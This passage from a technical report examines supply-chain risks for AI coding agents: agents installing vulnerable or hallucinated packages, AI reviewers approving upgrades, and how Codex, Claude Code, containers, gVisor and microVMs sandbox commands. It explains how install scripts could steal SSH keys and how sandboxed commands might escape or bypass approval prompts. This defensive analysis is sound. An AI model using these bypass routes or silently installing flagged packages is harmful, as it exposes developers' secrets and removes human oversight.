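No configuration refused a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs. Opus 4.8 mentioned the vulnerability after installing the version in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. The other seven configurations never mentioned it. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the Purdue figures to this behavior, but it can explain only part of them, because in their scenario the project had already specified the version, while many of the agents in the Purdue data chose versions themselves.

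The usefulness of a late warning depends on whether the package is vulnerable or malicious. A vulnerable package does no harm until someone exploits it, so the developer still has time to change the version, but a malicious one may have stolen the developer's keys before the warning appears. If the installation ran in a sandbox without keys, the developer can still destroy the sandbox and reject the package.

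Changing the harness sometimes reversed the result. With the untrusted registry on the same machine, Opus 4.8 caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With the registry on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 failed every time in Claude Code and passed every time in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause before each command and Copilot CLI's security instructions. But they swapped the whole harness, so the comparison can't show which feature made the difference. Still, a model's safety result in one harness may not hold in another.

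Extra instructions helped only with the danger they mentioned. Across three GPT models in Codex CLI, telling the agent to examine package sources raised detection of the registry address in the dependency list from 0 to as much as 93 percent, but detection of a vulnerable version stayed at zero. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known vulnerabilities, it rejected the vulnerable version in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

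They also wrote a check that runs before each install command, whatever the model produces. It examines the package's name, age and source, searches a vulnerability database, and blocks the command if the package fails any of these tests. It caught the problem in 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant for, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the misleading error message, which every agent had caught.

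The 10 of 11 result is a best case, since Bagmar and Saraf designed the check around these scenarios. The check also reads only install commands, so it misses tools that install the packages listed in a project's files without naming them in the command. The study didn't test human developers on the same projects, so it can't show that agents are worse than people at this.

### Invented package names

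At first, an invented package name only causes an installation error. It becomes dangerous when an attacker learns which names models tend to invent and publishes malware under one of them. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the newest measurements of how often models invent package names. In April 2026, Churilov gave about 40,000 Python and JavaScript requests to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, counting a name as invented if no such package existed when the model produced it. Invented names made up between 3.63 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions, and 2.15 to 3.39 percent of answers contained at least one.

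Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent. The largest correction was for valid imports that had been counted as invented packages, because many Python packages have one name in the registry and another in the code that imports them. Djire (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that other studies had made a similar error by counting parts of a language's standard library as invented packages. Older and higher figures therefore need some caution.

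The five models shared 104 invented names, and 54 of these were one character away from a real package's name. One malicious package under a shared name could reach users of several AI companies' models. Only 25 of 2,282 invented names had an owner about six months later, and at least one of those 25 packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. At least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

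Churilov tested models that couldn't look anything up, so the rates don't apply directly to agents. An agent can query the registry, and it will find out that a name is unregistered when the installation fails. But looking things up doesn't fully solve the problem. Djire found that giving models retrieved information lowered the rate of invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

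A check in the harness doesn't rely on the model. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the change. But once an attacker registers the name, the package exists and its latest release is the malicious one, so YUL's test would probably accept it. A check on the package's age, like the one Bagmar and Saraf included, has a better chance of stopping it.

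### AI reviewers and automatic merging

Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate look for newer releases and open a pull request for each upgrade. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that Java projects adopted security updates after 9 days when a bot opened the pull request and after 89 days when a developer did. The bots also create a lot of review work, which AI systems have begun to take over.

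Since April 2026, a team can assign a vulnerable dependency to Copilot, Claude or Codex (GitHub, *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, 2026). The agent drafts the upgrade and tries to repair any tests that the upgrade breaks. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic code reviews to pull requests from bots. In September, it added formal approval (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This feature is still in public preview and is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approvals can count toward a project's required approvals. A team that used all three features could merge an upgrade that no person had read.

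*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only recorded reviewers for 57.63 percent of the agent-written pull requests that had any review, and people were the only ones for 8.08 percent. These figures cover all kinds of changes, not just changes to dependencies, and a person may read a pull request without leaving a comment.

There is little evidence on whether AI reviewers make good decisions about upgrades, and there appears to be no controlled study of AI approving them. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) comes close, but it only predicts which upgrades need an agent to repair the project's code and leaves the rest to normal review. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), earlier work on code in general found that projects adopt AI reviewers' suggestions far less often than people's. *An Evaluation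 of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) describes earlier comparisons in which models checking for malicious packages raised frequent false alarms and gave inconsistent verdicts.

A few companies let agents approve dependency upgrades anyway. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes a program, built on a language model, that goes through the company's open Dependabot pull requests every night, merges the routine ones without supervision and leaves the rest to people. The company's reason, that people review the seventeenth small upgrade less carefully than the first, is plausible. But one company's description of its own tool can't establish how often such a program approves upgrades it should have stopped.

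Records of merged pull requests show how fast projects accept upgrades, but not whether they should have accepted them. In nf-core, a community that maintains scientific data pipelines, *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) found that projects merged 98.46 percent of Renovate's pull requests and 72.13 percent of Dependabot's. The median time to merge was about 10 hours for Renovate and 13 hours for Dependabot. For Galaxy, a platform for scientific analysis, *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found that 68.61 percent of Dependabot's pull requests were merged, with a median time to merge of about 8 hours.

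Fast merging also spreads malicious releases. daily.dev's *Renovate & Dependabot*, a summary of another article, reports that Dependabot began proposing the malicious axios release within 5 minutes of its publication in March. According to the summary, 895 repositories upgraded to it, and 95 bot pull requests merged automatically, some without any human involvement. The summary doesn't suggest that an AI reviewer approved them. Automatic merging often requires only that the tests pass, and malicious packages can pass them.

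An AI reviewer might do better than that. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's experiments, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time when asked for a quick security review. A model may well notice more when reviewing is its only task. In that experiment, though, the package was already on the machine, where the model could examine it. A reviewer that sees only the pull request for an upgrade may have just a few changed version numbers to judge. And if the project tests every pull request, the new package has usually run on the test machine before any reviewer, human or AI, decides whether to accept it.

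## Limits set by the operating system on each command

An install script can run before anyone has reviewed its package, so any limits on it must be in place when the install command starts. An operating system can apply such limits to a single command without a container or a virtual machine. The command runs on the developer's own machine, with the usual tools and files, but the kernel blocks some of its requests.

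### How a restricted command starts

The harness first starts a small helper process, which passes the restrictions to the kernel and then launches the command under them. The kernel then checks the command's requests against the policy. If the command tries to write to a forbidden folder, the system call returns an error and the file stays as it was. The harness passes the error message to the model like any other output, so the model may try another approach or request more access.

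Every process the command starts has the same restrictions, so if npm launches an install script and the script launches a program it has just downloaded, one policy applies to all three. NVIDIA says attackers often get around checks in the harness by using an approved tool to call a more restricted one.

Codex users can choose a sandbox setting instead of writing kernel rules themselves. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three settings. One blocks a command from writing files, one lets it write only inside the workspace (the project folder), and one runs it without a sandbox. Codex translates the chosen setting into whatever restrictions the operating system supports. It also has permission profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* defines as named policies that combine rules for files with rules for network destinations.

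### macOS and Linux

On a Mac, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into macOS. The harness supplies a set of rules called a profile, and the kernel checks file and network operations against it. Child processes inherit the profile. Codex generates its profile as needed, so changing the policy doesn't require changing files on disk.

Linux has several features that a harness can combine. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. In that view, the whole disk can be read-only except for the project folder, or the network can have no outside connection. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces and starts a command in them. Anything the command launches starts in the same namespaces.

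Bubblewrap normally needs the kernel to let ordinary users create namespaces, which Ubuntu has restricted by default since version 24.04. Anthropic tells users to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's guide to sandboxing in Codex gives a command that lifts the restriction for the whole machine, which is simpler but removes a protection against every other program.

Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts access to files. A process tells the kernel which kinds of file operation to restrict and in which folders each is still allowed, and the kernel refuses those operations everywhere else. A system-call filter, which Linux calls seccomp, checks each system call and its simpler arguments. It can refuse every attempt to open a network connection, but it can't limit access to particular files because it can't read file names. Child processes inherit both restrictions and can't remove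 them.

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock to control file access and seccomp to block the network. Vaughan (2026) lists bubblewrap alongside them. Claude Code relies on bubblewrap and has an optional seccomp filter for Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Without the filter, a sandboxed command could use a socket to contact a program outside the sandbox.

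### Windows

Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* reports that Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited a coding agent. AppContainer, the built-in sandbox for apps, works for an app whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may run almost any tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated the agent from the user's actual project and tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. OpenAI also considered labeling the project as low-integrity, but then every low-integrity process on the machine could have written to it.

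Codex instead uses process tokens, the records Windows consults to decide what a process may do. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the account running the command and at least one identity listed in the token have permission. Codex created an identity called sandbox-write for this list and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folders the user chooses. In the first version, Windows would normally have blocked a command that tried to change the developer's SSH settings, because the account had permission to change them but no identity on the list did.

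Restricting the network was harder. The first version set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, so most package managers and similar tools couldn't connect, but a program that ignored the variables still could. Wiesen called this protection "advisory" and considered it too weak. Windows Firewall could block traffic properly, but it couldn't target only processes with a restricted token, and a rule for the user's account would have blocked the user's other programs too.

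Codex therefore creates two extra Windows accounts and blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Commands that shouldn't have network access run under that account, and their child processes inherit both the account and the restricted token. The drawback is that someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads* reports that OpenAI has published the sandbox's code, so outsiders can check the design.

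*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for this difference in strength. Limits that a process can ignore, such as the variables in the first Windows version, score 1. Limits that the kernel enforces and that can't be undone once applied score 3. The scale is still under review, and a score of 3 doesn't show that the limits are sensible.

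### The default limits in Codex

Codex's standard profile for a project lets commands write inside the project folder so that the agent can edit code without asking about every change. The .git and .codex folders inside it stay read-only. The .git folder can contain hooks, which are commands that Git runs automatically, and the .codex folder can contain Codex's own settings. A command that could edit these hooks or settings might arrange for code to run later without the same limits.

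Commands can also read most of what the user can read, because build tools need that access. They have no network access, so they can't upload or download anything.

The limits on files and the network depend on each other. Anthropic argues that a hijacked agent without network limits could send out the user's SSH keys, and that without file limits it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

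Users can adjust file and network access for a particular task. In OpenAI's example of a job that organizes photos, commands could change files in the Pictures folder but have no network access. For a code review, the user could make the source files read-only and allow access to online documentation.

OpenAI decided against running commands in a container or virtual machine by default because developers tend to customize their laptops, and copying that setup into a container can take work. Some tasks also depend on tools that run on the host. Running commands directly on the host makes the sandbox easy to adopt, but the agent works on the real project rather than a copy, and its commands share the host's kernel.

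### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox has similar limits, but users have to turn it on. Commands can then write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read almost the whole machine, but they can't contact an outside host until someone approves it. Windows users have to run the sandbox in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows.

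Claude Code's list of files that commands can't change is longer than the one OpenAI gives for Codex. It includes Claude Code's settings, hooks and skills, the file that lists a project's MCP servers, shell startup files, and the settings folders of two common code editors. A user can unprotect one of these files only by turning off the sandbox's file limits entirely.

These rules apply only to shell commands and the processes they start, not to hooks, MCP servers or Claude Code's own tools. Claude Code's tools follow separate permission rules, which the harness checks before a tool runs. The Read tool can therefore open a file even if the user has set the sandbox to block reads of it, and the tool that fetches web pages isn't limited to the list of approved hosts.

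For this reason, Anthropic says the command sandbox isn't enough by itself when nobody is watching the agent. A user can also run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, and can leave the command sandbox on inside it.

### A package install under the default limits

Suppose the developer's agent has changed the manifest to request webclient 3 and now runs `npm install` in Codex with the standard profile. npm starts normally because it can read its own program files and the project's manifest. It can also read its settings file in the developer's home folder, which may contain a token for a private registry. It then tries to fetch the list of available versions from the registry, but the profile blocks network access and the connection fails. Unless the packages are already in npm's cache, the install stops before any of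 the new code runs. Course slides from UT Austin warn students about this default, noting that "installs fail without" network access.

Codex now asks the developer for permission to go beyond the sandbox. What happens next depends on how the developer grants it.

If the approval lets the command run outside the sandbox, the install works, but the limits on both writing and network access are removed. An install script in the bits package would then have all the developer's permissions. Codex also supports rules that let certain commands run outside the sandbox every time. Such a rule for `npm install` would reduce the number of approval prompts, but it would remove the sandbox where it is most needed.

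The developer could instead turn on network access in the settings and keep the other limits. npm then downloads the packages and writes them to the project folder. The install script runs as a child of npm and inherits its limits, so it can't change a shell startup file or another project. It can still read the SSH keys, and if the developer has opened the whole network, it can send them anywhere.

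npm may still run into a smaller problem, because it normally saves copies of its downloads in the home folder, outside the project, and the sandbox blocks that write too. Anthropic names npm among the tools that may need write access to an extra folder. Granting access to that one folder is much safer than running npm outside the sandbox.

When Claude Code's sandbox is on and set to approve sandboxed commands automatically, the same install starts without a permission prompt. When npm tries to contact the registry, the command waits while Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow that host. The developer can allow it for the current session or permanently. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the hosts instead, and its approval lasts for only one command.

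Approving access to the registry doesn't allow connections to other servers. If a package's install script tries to contact another server, the developer sees a new prompt naming that server. The malicious axios release downloaded its main program from the attacker's server, so a developer with this setup should have seen a prompt with an unfamiliar address. The address is a better clue that something is wrong than the words `npm install`, although a developer in a hurry might still approve the connection.

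When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, for instance because npm can't save its downloads, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. By default, the developer first sees an approval prompt labeled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". But if the developer has already added a rule allowing npm commands, that rule also approves the retry, which then runs with full access and no prompt. A team can prevent this by turning off retries outside the sandbox.

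### Fewer questions

The alternative to enforced limits is to ask the user about every command. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users there had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let the agent do anything. NVIDIA's security testers say manual approval is the most common way to manage the risk, but they warn of habituation, where people start to approve risky actions without reviewing them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. It is likely when an agent runs dozens of commands a minute.

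Even careful users can't tell from a command's text what it will do. The personal blog Arrange Act Assert points out that someone who sees `npm install` approves that step, but the danger may be in what it starts. A kernel rule also applies to the later steps, and it doesn't depend on the user staying alert.

Claude Almanac, an unofficial reference site, reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent in testing, citing Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it doesn't measure whether people answer the remaining prompts more carefully or whether the sandbox prevented any harm.

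Sandboxing probably helps less with dependency upgrades than with other work. Editing code and running tests can often stay inside the sandbox, but installing a new package normally requires network access, so users will likely still be asked to approve many installs. Wrong answers to these requests are also among the most damaging.

NVIDIA recommends asking the user for approval each time an action would break the sandbox's limits, and considers a single approval for repeated runs inadequate. Claude Code and Codex both allow lasting approvals, Claude Code for a host and Codex for a type of action. Asking every time is safer only if it happens rarely, because users who see frequent prompts start approving them out of habit again. NVIDIA seems to recognize this, since it wants manual approval to be an infrequent fallback.

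Codex can also send these requests to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI stresses that this only changes who decides on each request, and doesn't enlarge the sandbox or turn on the network. This reduces the user's work, but a model then decides whether to let an install past the limits.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA divides its advice into mandatory controls, meant to stop the most serious attacks, and recommended ones that reduce the remaining risk. The table compares most of these controls with the default behavior of the two sandboxes.

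| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Codex, standard profile | Claude Code, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit network access | Mandatory | No access | Approved hosts only, in most modes |
| Block writes outside the project | Mandatory | Yes, apart from temporary folders | Yes, apart from a temporary folder |
| Block writes to configuration files | Mandatory | Some folders in the project | A longer list |
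| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | No | No |
| Sandbox hooks and MCP servers too | Recommended | Not MCP servers | No |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | No | No |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Optional | Optional |

Both products largely meet the mandatory controls, with some gaps in the protection of configuration files. NVIDIA would also protect the instruction files that agents read at the start of a task, such as CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't mention them. An attacker who changes one of these files can influence every later session, even though the files contain text rather than code.

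NVIDIA also suggests that a company first block access to its most sensitive files in a way no user can override. The agent could then read and write freely in the project, except for configuration files, and use a few specific resources outside it, such as the one SSH key it needs for GitLab. Everything else would require approval. NVIDIA bases this advice on its testers' experience and doesn't give test results, so the line between mandatory and recommended is a matter of judgment.

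### Secrets that commands can still read

In NVIDIA's list, blocking reads outside the project is recommended but not required, and neither sandbox does it by default. One objection is that a sandbox should stop a malicious package from reading the developer's keys. OpenAI defends the default on the grounds that commands have no network access. That defense works for a test run that needs no connection, but much less well for an install.

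On Windows, Codex uses separate accounts, and Windows accounts can't normally read each other's personal folders. This would have kept many of the user's secrets out of reach, but Codex is supposed to read whatever the user can, so OpenAI designed the setup to give those accounts access to the user's folder.

A Codex profile can make a file, or every file whose name matches a pattern, unreadable without affecting writes to the project. Claude Code can block credential files and remove chosen environment variables before a command starts. It has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only those the user names.

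Some products block an obvious target for attackers by default. GitLab's agent sandbox, built on Anthropic's software, blocks access to the folder that holds SSH keys. This is easier for GitLab because its agents run on build machines, while developers may need the keys on their laptops for ordinary work with Git.

It is safer to block the whole home folder and then allow only what the task needs, because this also protects secrets the user has forgotten about. Claude Code has a setting that does this for commands. Compilers in system folders should still work, but tools installed in the home folder may fail until the user allows access to them. Willison and his colleagues built their sandboxes on the same principle, so commands can access only the folders and hosts that the user allows.

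Blocking the home folder doesn't protect a key stored inside the project. NVIDIA notes that projects often contain keys, for instance in .env files, which hold a program's settings. Users can make those files unreadable too, but a test that needs the key may then fail. NVIDIA recommends secret injection, which gives a program access to a service without giving the agent the key.

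## A fresh container or virtual machine for each run

With operating-system limits, commands still run on the developer's own machine, so someone has to identify each secret there and block access to it. A container or virtual machine has a separate file system containing only what the harness has put there, so an install script can't read the developer's SSH keys unless someone has copied or mounted them into it.

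A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and microVMs are virtual machines built to start quickly. According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), coding agents commonly use a separate container for each request, while agents that search the web can share one. Coding tasks change files and leave programs running, so two tasks in the same container could interfere with each other.

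### One run from start to finish

Suppose a harness tries the upgrade to webclient 3 in a new container. The run has seven steps.

1. **Choose a fixed image.** The image contains the operating system's files, npm and the program that runs JavaScript. The harness identifies it by a checksum of its contents, because a label such as "latest" may point to a different image tomorrow.
2. **Create the environment.** The container software builds a file system from the image and adds an empty layer on top for changes. The run can then write files without altering the image.
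3. **Mount the inputs.** Mounting makes a folder from the host visible inside the container. The harness mounts the project as read-only, and the run works on a copy.
4. **Set the limits.** The harness might allow two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and ten minutes.
5. **Run the commands.** npm installs the packages, the install script in the bits package runs, and then the tests run.
6. **Collect named outputs.** The harness copies out the new lockfile and the test report, and nothing else.
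7. **Destroy the environment.** The container software stops any remaining processes and deletes the layer of changes.

The memory limit is hard to choose because a run's memory use can rise sharply for a short time. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on coding tasks, each in its own container. Memory use stayed near 185 MB for most of a run, but tests and installations pushed it to between 500 MB and 2 GB. The most extreme run averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB for only seconds. A limit near that peak would have reserved memory the run hardly ever used, but a limit near the average would have killed its tests.

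Killing the container would also have destroyed the agent's conversation with the model, because the harness was running inside it. If the harness runs outside the container, only the sandbox is lost, and the harness can try again with a higher limit.

### What a fresh start removes

Destroying the sandbox after each run removes files that a package left behind, such as the startup file in the malicious litellm release. It also ends background processes and deletes any token supplied for the task.

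Anything kept after a run can preserve harmful changes made during it. If the harness mounts the real project folder as writable, an install script could alter a file that the developer later runs on the host. Copying out only the lockfile and the test report avoids this, although someone still has to review the lockfile.

Shared caches carry a similar risk. A team may let all its sandboxes use one folder of downloaded packages and compiled files to save time. If every run can write to that folder, a malicious package can alter what the next run uses. The lockfile's checksums should expose an altered download, but they don't cover compiled files. It is safer to make the cache read-only for ordinary runs and have a separate job fill it.

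### The same file request in three designs

The main designs differ in which program answers a system call. Suppose the install script in bits opens package.json, the project's manifest.

In an ordinary container, a script's request to open a file goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel looks up the file's name in the container's view of the disk, checks permissions and returns a handle, a number the script can use to read the file. If the script tries to open the developer's SSH key instead, the kernel returns a "no such file" error, because the container's view doesn't include the folder that holds the key.

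A container shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, so one exploitable flaw in the parts of the kernel it can reach may be enough to break the boundary between them. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on microVM snapshots, points out that one such flaw can compromise every customer whose containers share the server. The boundary can also fail without a kernel flaw if someone starts the container with extra privileges or mounts a sensitive folder from the host.

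gVisor, which Google developed, adds a user-space kernel called the Sentry. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that the Sentry answers each system call with its own code and never passes one straight through to the host. When the script opens package.json, the Sentry handles the request, but it can't see the host's disk. A separate process called the Gofer controls the container's files.

By default, the Gofer gives the Sentry handles to the folders the container may use, and the Sentry opens package.json through one of them. gVisor's *Filesystem* calls this arrangement directfs. If an administrator turns it off, the Gofer must open each file for the Sentry. This is slower, but it lets gVisor restrict the Sentry's system calls more tightly.

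An attacker would need to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in something the Sentry can reach, such as the few host system calls it is allowed to make. The Sentry's code is separate from the host kernel's, so the two are unlikely to have the same flaws. But gVisor's developers must write their own version of every kernel feature, and programs that need a missing one may fail. *Sandlock* warns that this can affect build tools, which sometimes depend on subtle details of system calls.

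gVisor's default settings also illustrate the problem with mounts. It keeps changes to the container's own file system in a separate layer, but folders mounted from the host remain shared with it. An optional setting extends the layer to those folders, so that the originals stay unmodified.

In a microVM, the request for package.json goes to the guest kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel looks for the file on a virtual disk, which may be one large file on the host. If the contents are already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel returns them from there. Otherwise the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the virtual machine, reads the data from the large file. The host's kernel only handles a read of that file and doesn't look up the name package.json.

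Firecracker is a monitor for microVMs, and AWS uses it for Lambda, its service for running short programs. Kata Containers runs each container in its own small virtual machine but lets people manage it with ordinary container tools.

Code that takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. According to Prasakis, it would still have to escape the monitor to reach the host. It could also get out through a flaw in the parts of the host's kernel that support virtual machines.

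Prasakis considers ordinary containers weaker than microVMs. People disagree more about gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates it below full virtualization because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers reply that virtual machines depend on host code too. They argue that code that emulates hardware can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that a virtual machine monitor's supporting programs often run without a sandbox.

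They are right that using virtualization doesn't settle the question, though they have a product to defend. Their objection probably applies less to microVMs than to larger virtual machines, since a microVM emulates little hardware. For a coding agent, using either gVisor or a microVM instead of an ordinary container probably matters more than which of the two is used. None of the three can be relied on to stop attacks that exploit flaws in the processor, which every sandbox on the machine shares.

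### How long a sandbox takes to start

*Nanvix* (2026) compares several designs on the same server, using a tiny web server that returns a 32-byte message as the test program. With nothing running beforehand, the researchers sent a message and timed how long the answer took to arrive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each design.

| Environment | Median start | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 ms | 19 ms |
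| Nanvix | 28 ms | 41 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms |

Nanvix is the researchers' own system, so its result needs independent confirmation. It is also an early prototype that supports only 32-bit programs on a single processor core, which rules it out for many projects. The results for Firecracker and gVisor are more useful here, although they come from the developers of a competing system. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary container.

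The 125-millisecond start-up time that people still quote for Firecracker is AWS's own figure from 2018, when it released the software. Start-up took about eight times as long in the new test, partly because that test included setting up the network and waiting for the program's first response, so the two times are not directly comparable.

A tiny web server also needs far less than a software project does. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container from an image with three Python packages for data work. With no part of the image already on the machine, the code could run only after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15.0 seconds of that, and starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1 seconds.

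For coding tasks, the delay can be even longer. Zheng and colleagues found that preparing the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of each task's total time, not counting the image download. Tasks averaged 5.8 minutes with one model and 10.8 minutes with the other, so preparation took minutes. Most of that time went into changing file ownership throughout the image, and half of the images were larger than 3.5 GB. The delay came from one particular container setup, and a different configuration might avoid much of it.

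Creating many sandboxes at once adds further delays. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a lightweight alternative to containers for training coding agents. Even with this method, 35.3 percent of the preparation time went mainly into kernel work such as creating namespaces and starting processes.

### The cost of sixty fresh starts

The following figures are illustrative. An agent runs 60 commands, and the harness creates a new environment for each. The last column compares the total delay with 8.1 minutes, the median task length in Zheng and colleagues' study.

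| Time per start | 60 starts | Added to an 8.1-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 120 seconds | 25 percent |
| 125 milliseconds | 7.5 seconds | 1.5 percent |
| 28 milliseconds | 1.7 seconds | 0.3 percent |

A developer would notice a 2-second wait at each start, but a 125-millisecond delay would probably go unnoticed among the pauses while the model works. For very short commands, though, even 125 milliseconds is relatively long. *Sandlock* gives the example of a Python program that takes 50 milliseconds, so the start would take two and a half times as long as the program.

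The table also leaves out the work of passing results from one run to the next, such as getting the packages from `npm install` into the environment where the tests run. The harness could use a mount, a new image or a snapshot, but each can also carry over whatever an install script left behind.

Using one environment per task avoids most of this overhead because the environment starts only once. A reasonable compromise is to use a separate environment only for risky steps. The agent could edit code in its usual sandbox, try a dependency upgrade in a fresh one and, if the tests pass, keep only the new lockfile.

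### Memory and speed while running

An ordinary container adds little memory overhead because its processes use the host's kernel. Each virtual machine also needs memory for a guest kernel and its services. In the *Nanvix* tests, the web server needed roughly ten times as much memory in a small Linux virtual machine as in Nanvix.

That difference matters for a company that runs thousands of tiny programs, but for coding agents, the project's tools usually need more memory than the sandbox does. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if each agent reserved its peak memory, a machine with 128 GB could hold only 32 to 64 agents and would use less than 36 percent of its processor capacity.

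Once a program is running, the slowdown depends on how often it calls the kernel. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that containers often run pure computation at close to normal speed. It describes the slowdown in virtual machines as small or dependent on the workload.

The *Nanvix* test is a less favorable case because its program only receives and returns tiny messages, so it does very little computation. A message to the server and back took 0.12 milliseconds with an ordinary process, 0.24 with Firecracker and 0.39 with gVisor. These delays are tiny, but gVisor took more than three times as long as the ordinary process.

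Installing packages involves opening and writing many small files, so it is likely to slow down more than a long calculation would. These studies don't report how much more. A team considering gVisor or a microVM should time its own installation and tests in each.

### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox that later runs can start from. A team could start a microVM, install the project's packages, load them into memory and save the result. Each new run then skips those steps.

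Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, writes that a Lambda snapshot contains memory, the state of the virtual devices and the contents of the processor's registers. These let a program continue exactly where it stopped. AWS's *Working with snapshots* also lists the disk, background processes, open files and network connections. The service can copy one snapshot many times, although the connections may need to be reopened.

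Larger snapshots take longer to restore. In Sivaraman and colleagues' tests, restoring one took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.31 seconds for every 100 MB, so a 100 MB snapshot would take about 0.6 seconds and a 1,000 MB snapshot about 3.4 seconds. A single snapshot containing every package anyone might need would be slow to restore.

Preparing exactly the right packages is difficult because agents decide what they need as they go. In 30.8 percent of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent loaded new packages after its first turn. Sivaraman and colleagues' system, Readie, therefore keeps several smaller snapshots and picks the one it predicts will be ready soonest. Any missing packages load afterward.

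With 33 snapshots, Readie took an average of 0.8 seconds to prepare each of 1,535 data-science scripts. A single large image with common packages took 4.9 seconds, and installing the packages each time took 17.1 seconds. On a separate set of less familiar scripts, Readie's average rose to 1.9 seconds. All the scripts were in Python and from one field, so a JavaScript project with unusual dependencies might gain less.

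Copying memory also copies things that should differ between runs. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) identified this problem for cryptographic secrets. If a harness loads a private registry token before it takes the snapshot, every later copy contains the token, and an install script in any of them might find it. AWS warns that copies also share identifiers and random-number seeds. Two sandboxes could then generate the same secret key. AWS tells developers to create such values after each copy starts.

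Packages in a snapshot can also affect code that doesn't use them. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some packages modify others as they load, and those modifications remain in memory for every run that uses the snapshot. A malicious package in the snapshot would be running before the task began. The team also has to rebuild its snapshots after an upgrade, or runs may keep using the old version.

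### Going back a step

An agent can also use a snapshot to undo a failed attempt. If webclient 3 breaks the project, the harness can restore the sandbox as it was before the installation. Deleting the failed command from the agent's conversation wouldn't remove the packages it installed.

The snapshot has to restore files and memory together. If it restores only the files, a running program may still rely on contents that no longer exist, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*. They ran E2B, a widely used sandbox system, on their own machines, and it took 1,072 milliseconds to save a snapshot and 425 milliseconds to restore it.

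DeltaBox, the researchers' own system, took 10.8 milliseconds to save a snapshot and 1.9 to restore one. It is fast because it records only what has changed since the last snapshot, which in their coding tasks averaged 12.2 percent of the memory and about 0.005 percent of the files. The fastest restores depend on keeping a copy of the program in the machine's memory, and without one, restoring took 9.3 milliseconds. An agent that tries many solutions and often backtracks would benefit most, while saving a second makes no difference to someone who undoes one upgrade a day.

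*Safe to Resume?* (2026) stresses that restoring a sandbox, like destroying one, doesn't undo anything that happened outside it. The paper also reports that E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them. Destroying a sandbox therefore doesn't remove a password from a snapshot taken while the password was in memory.

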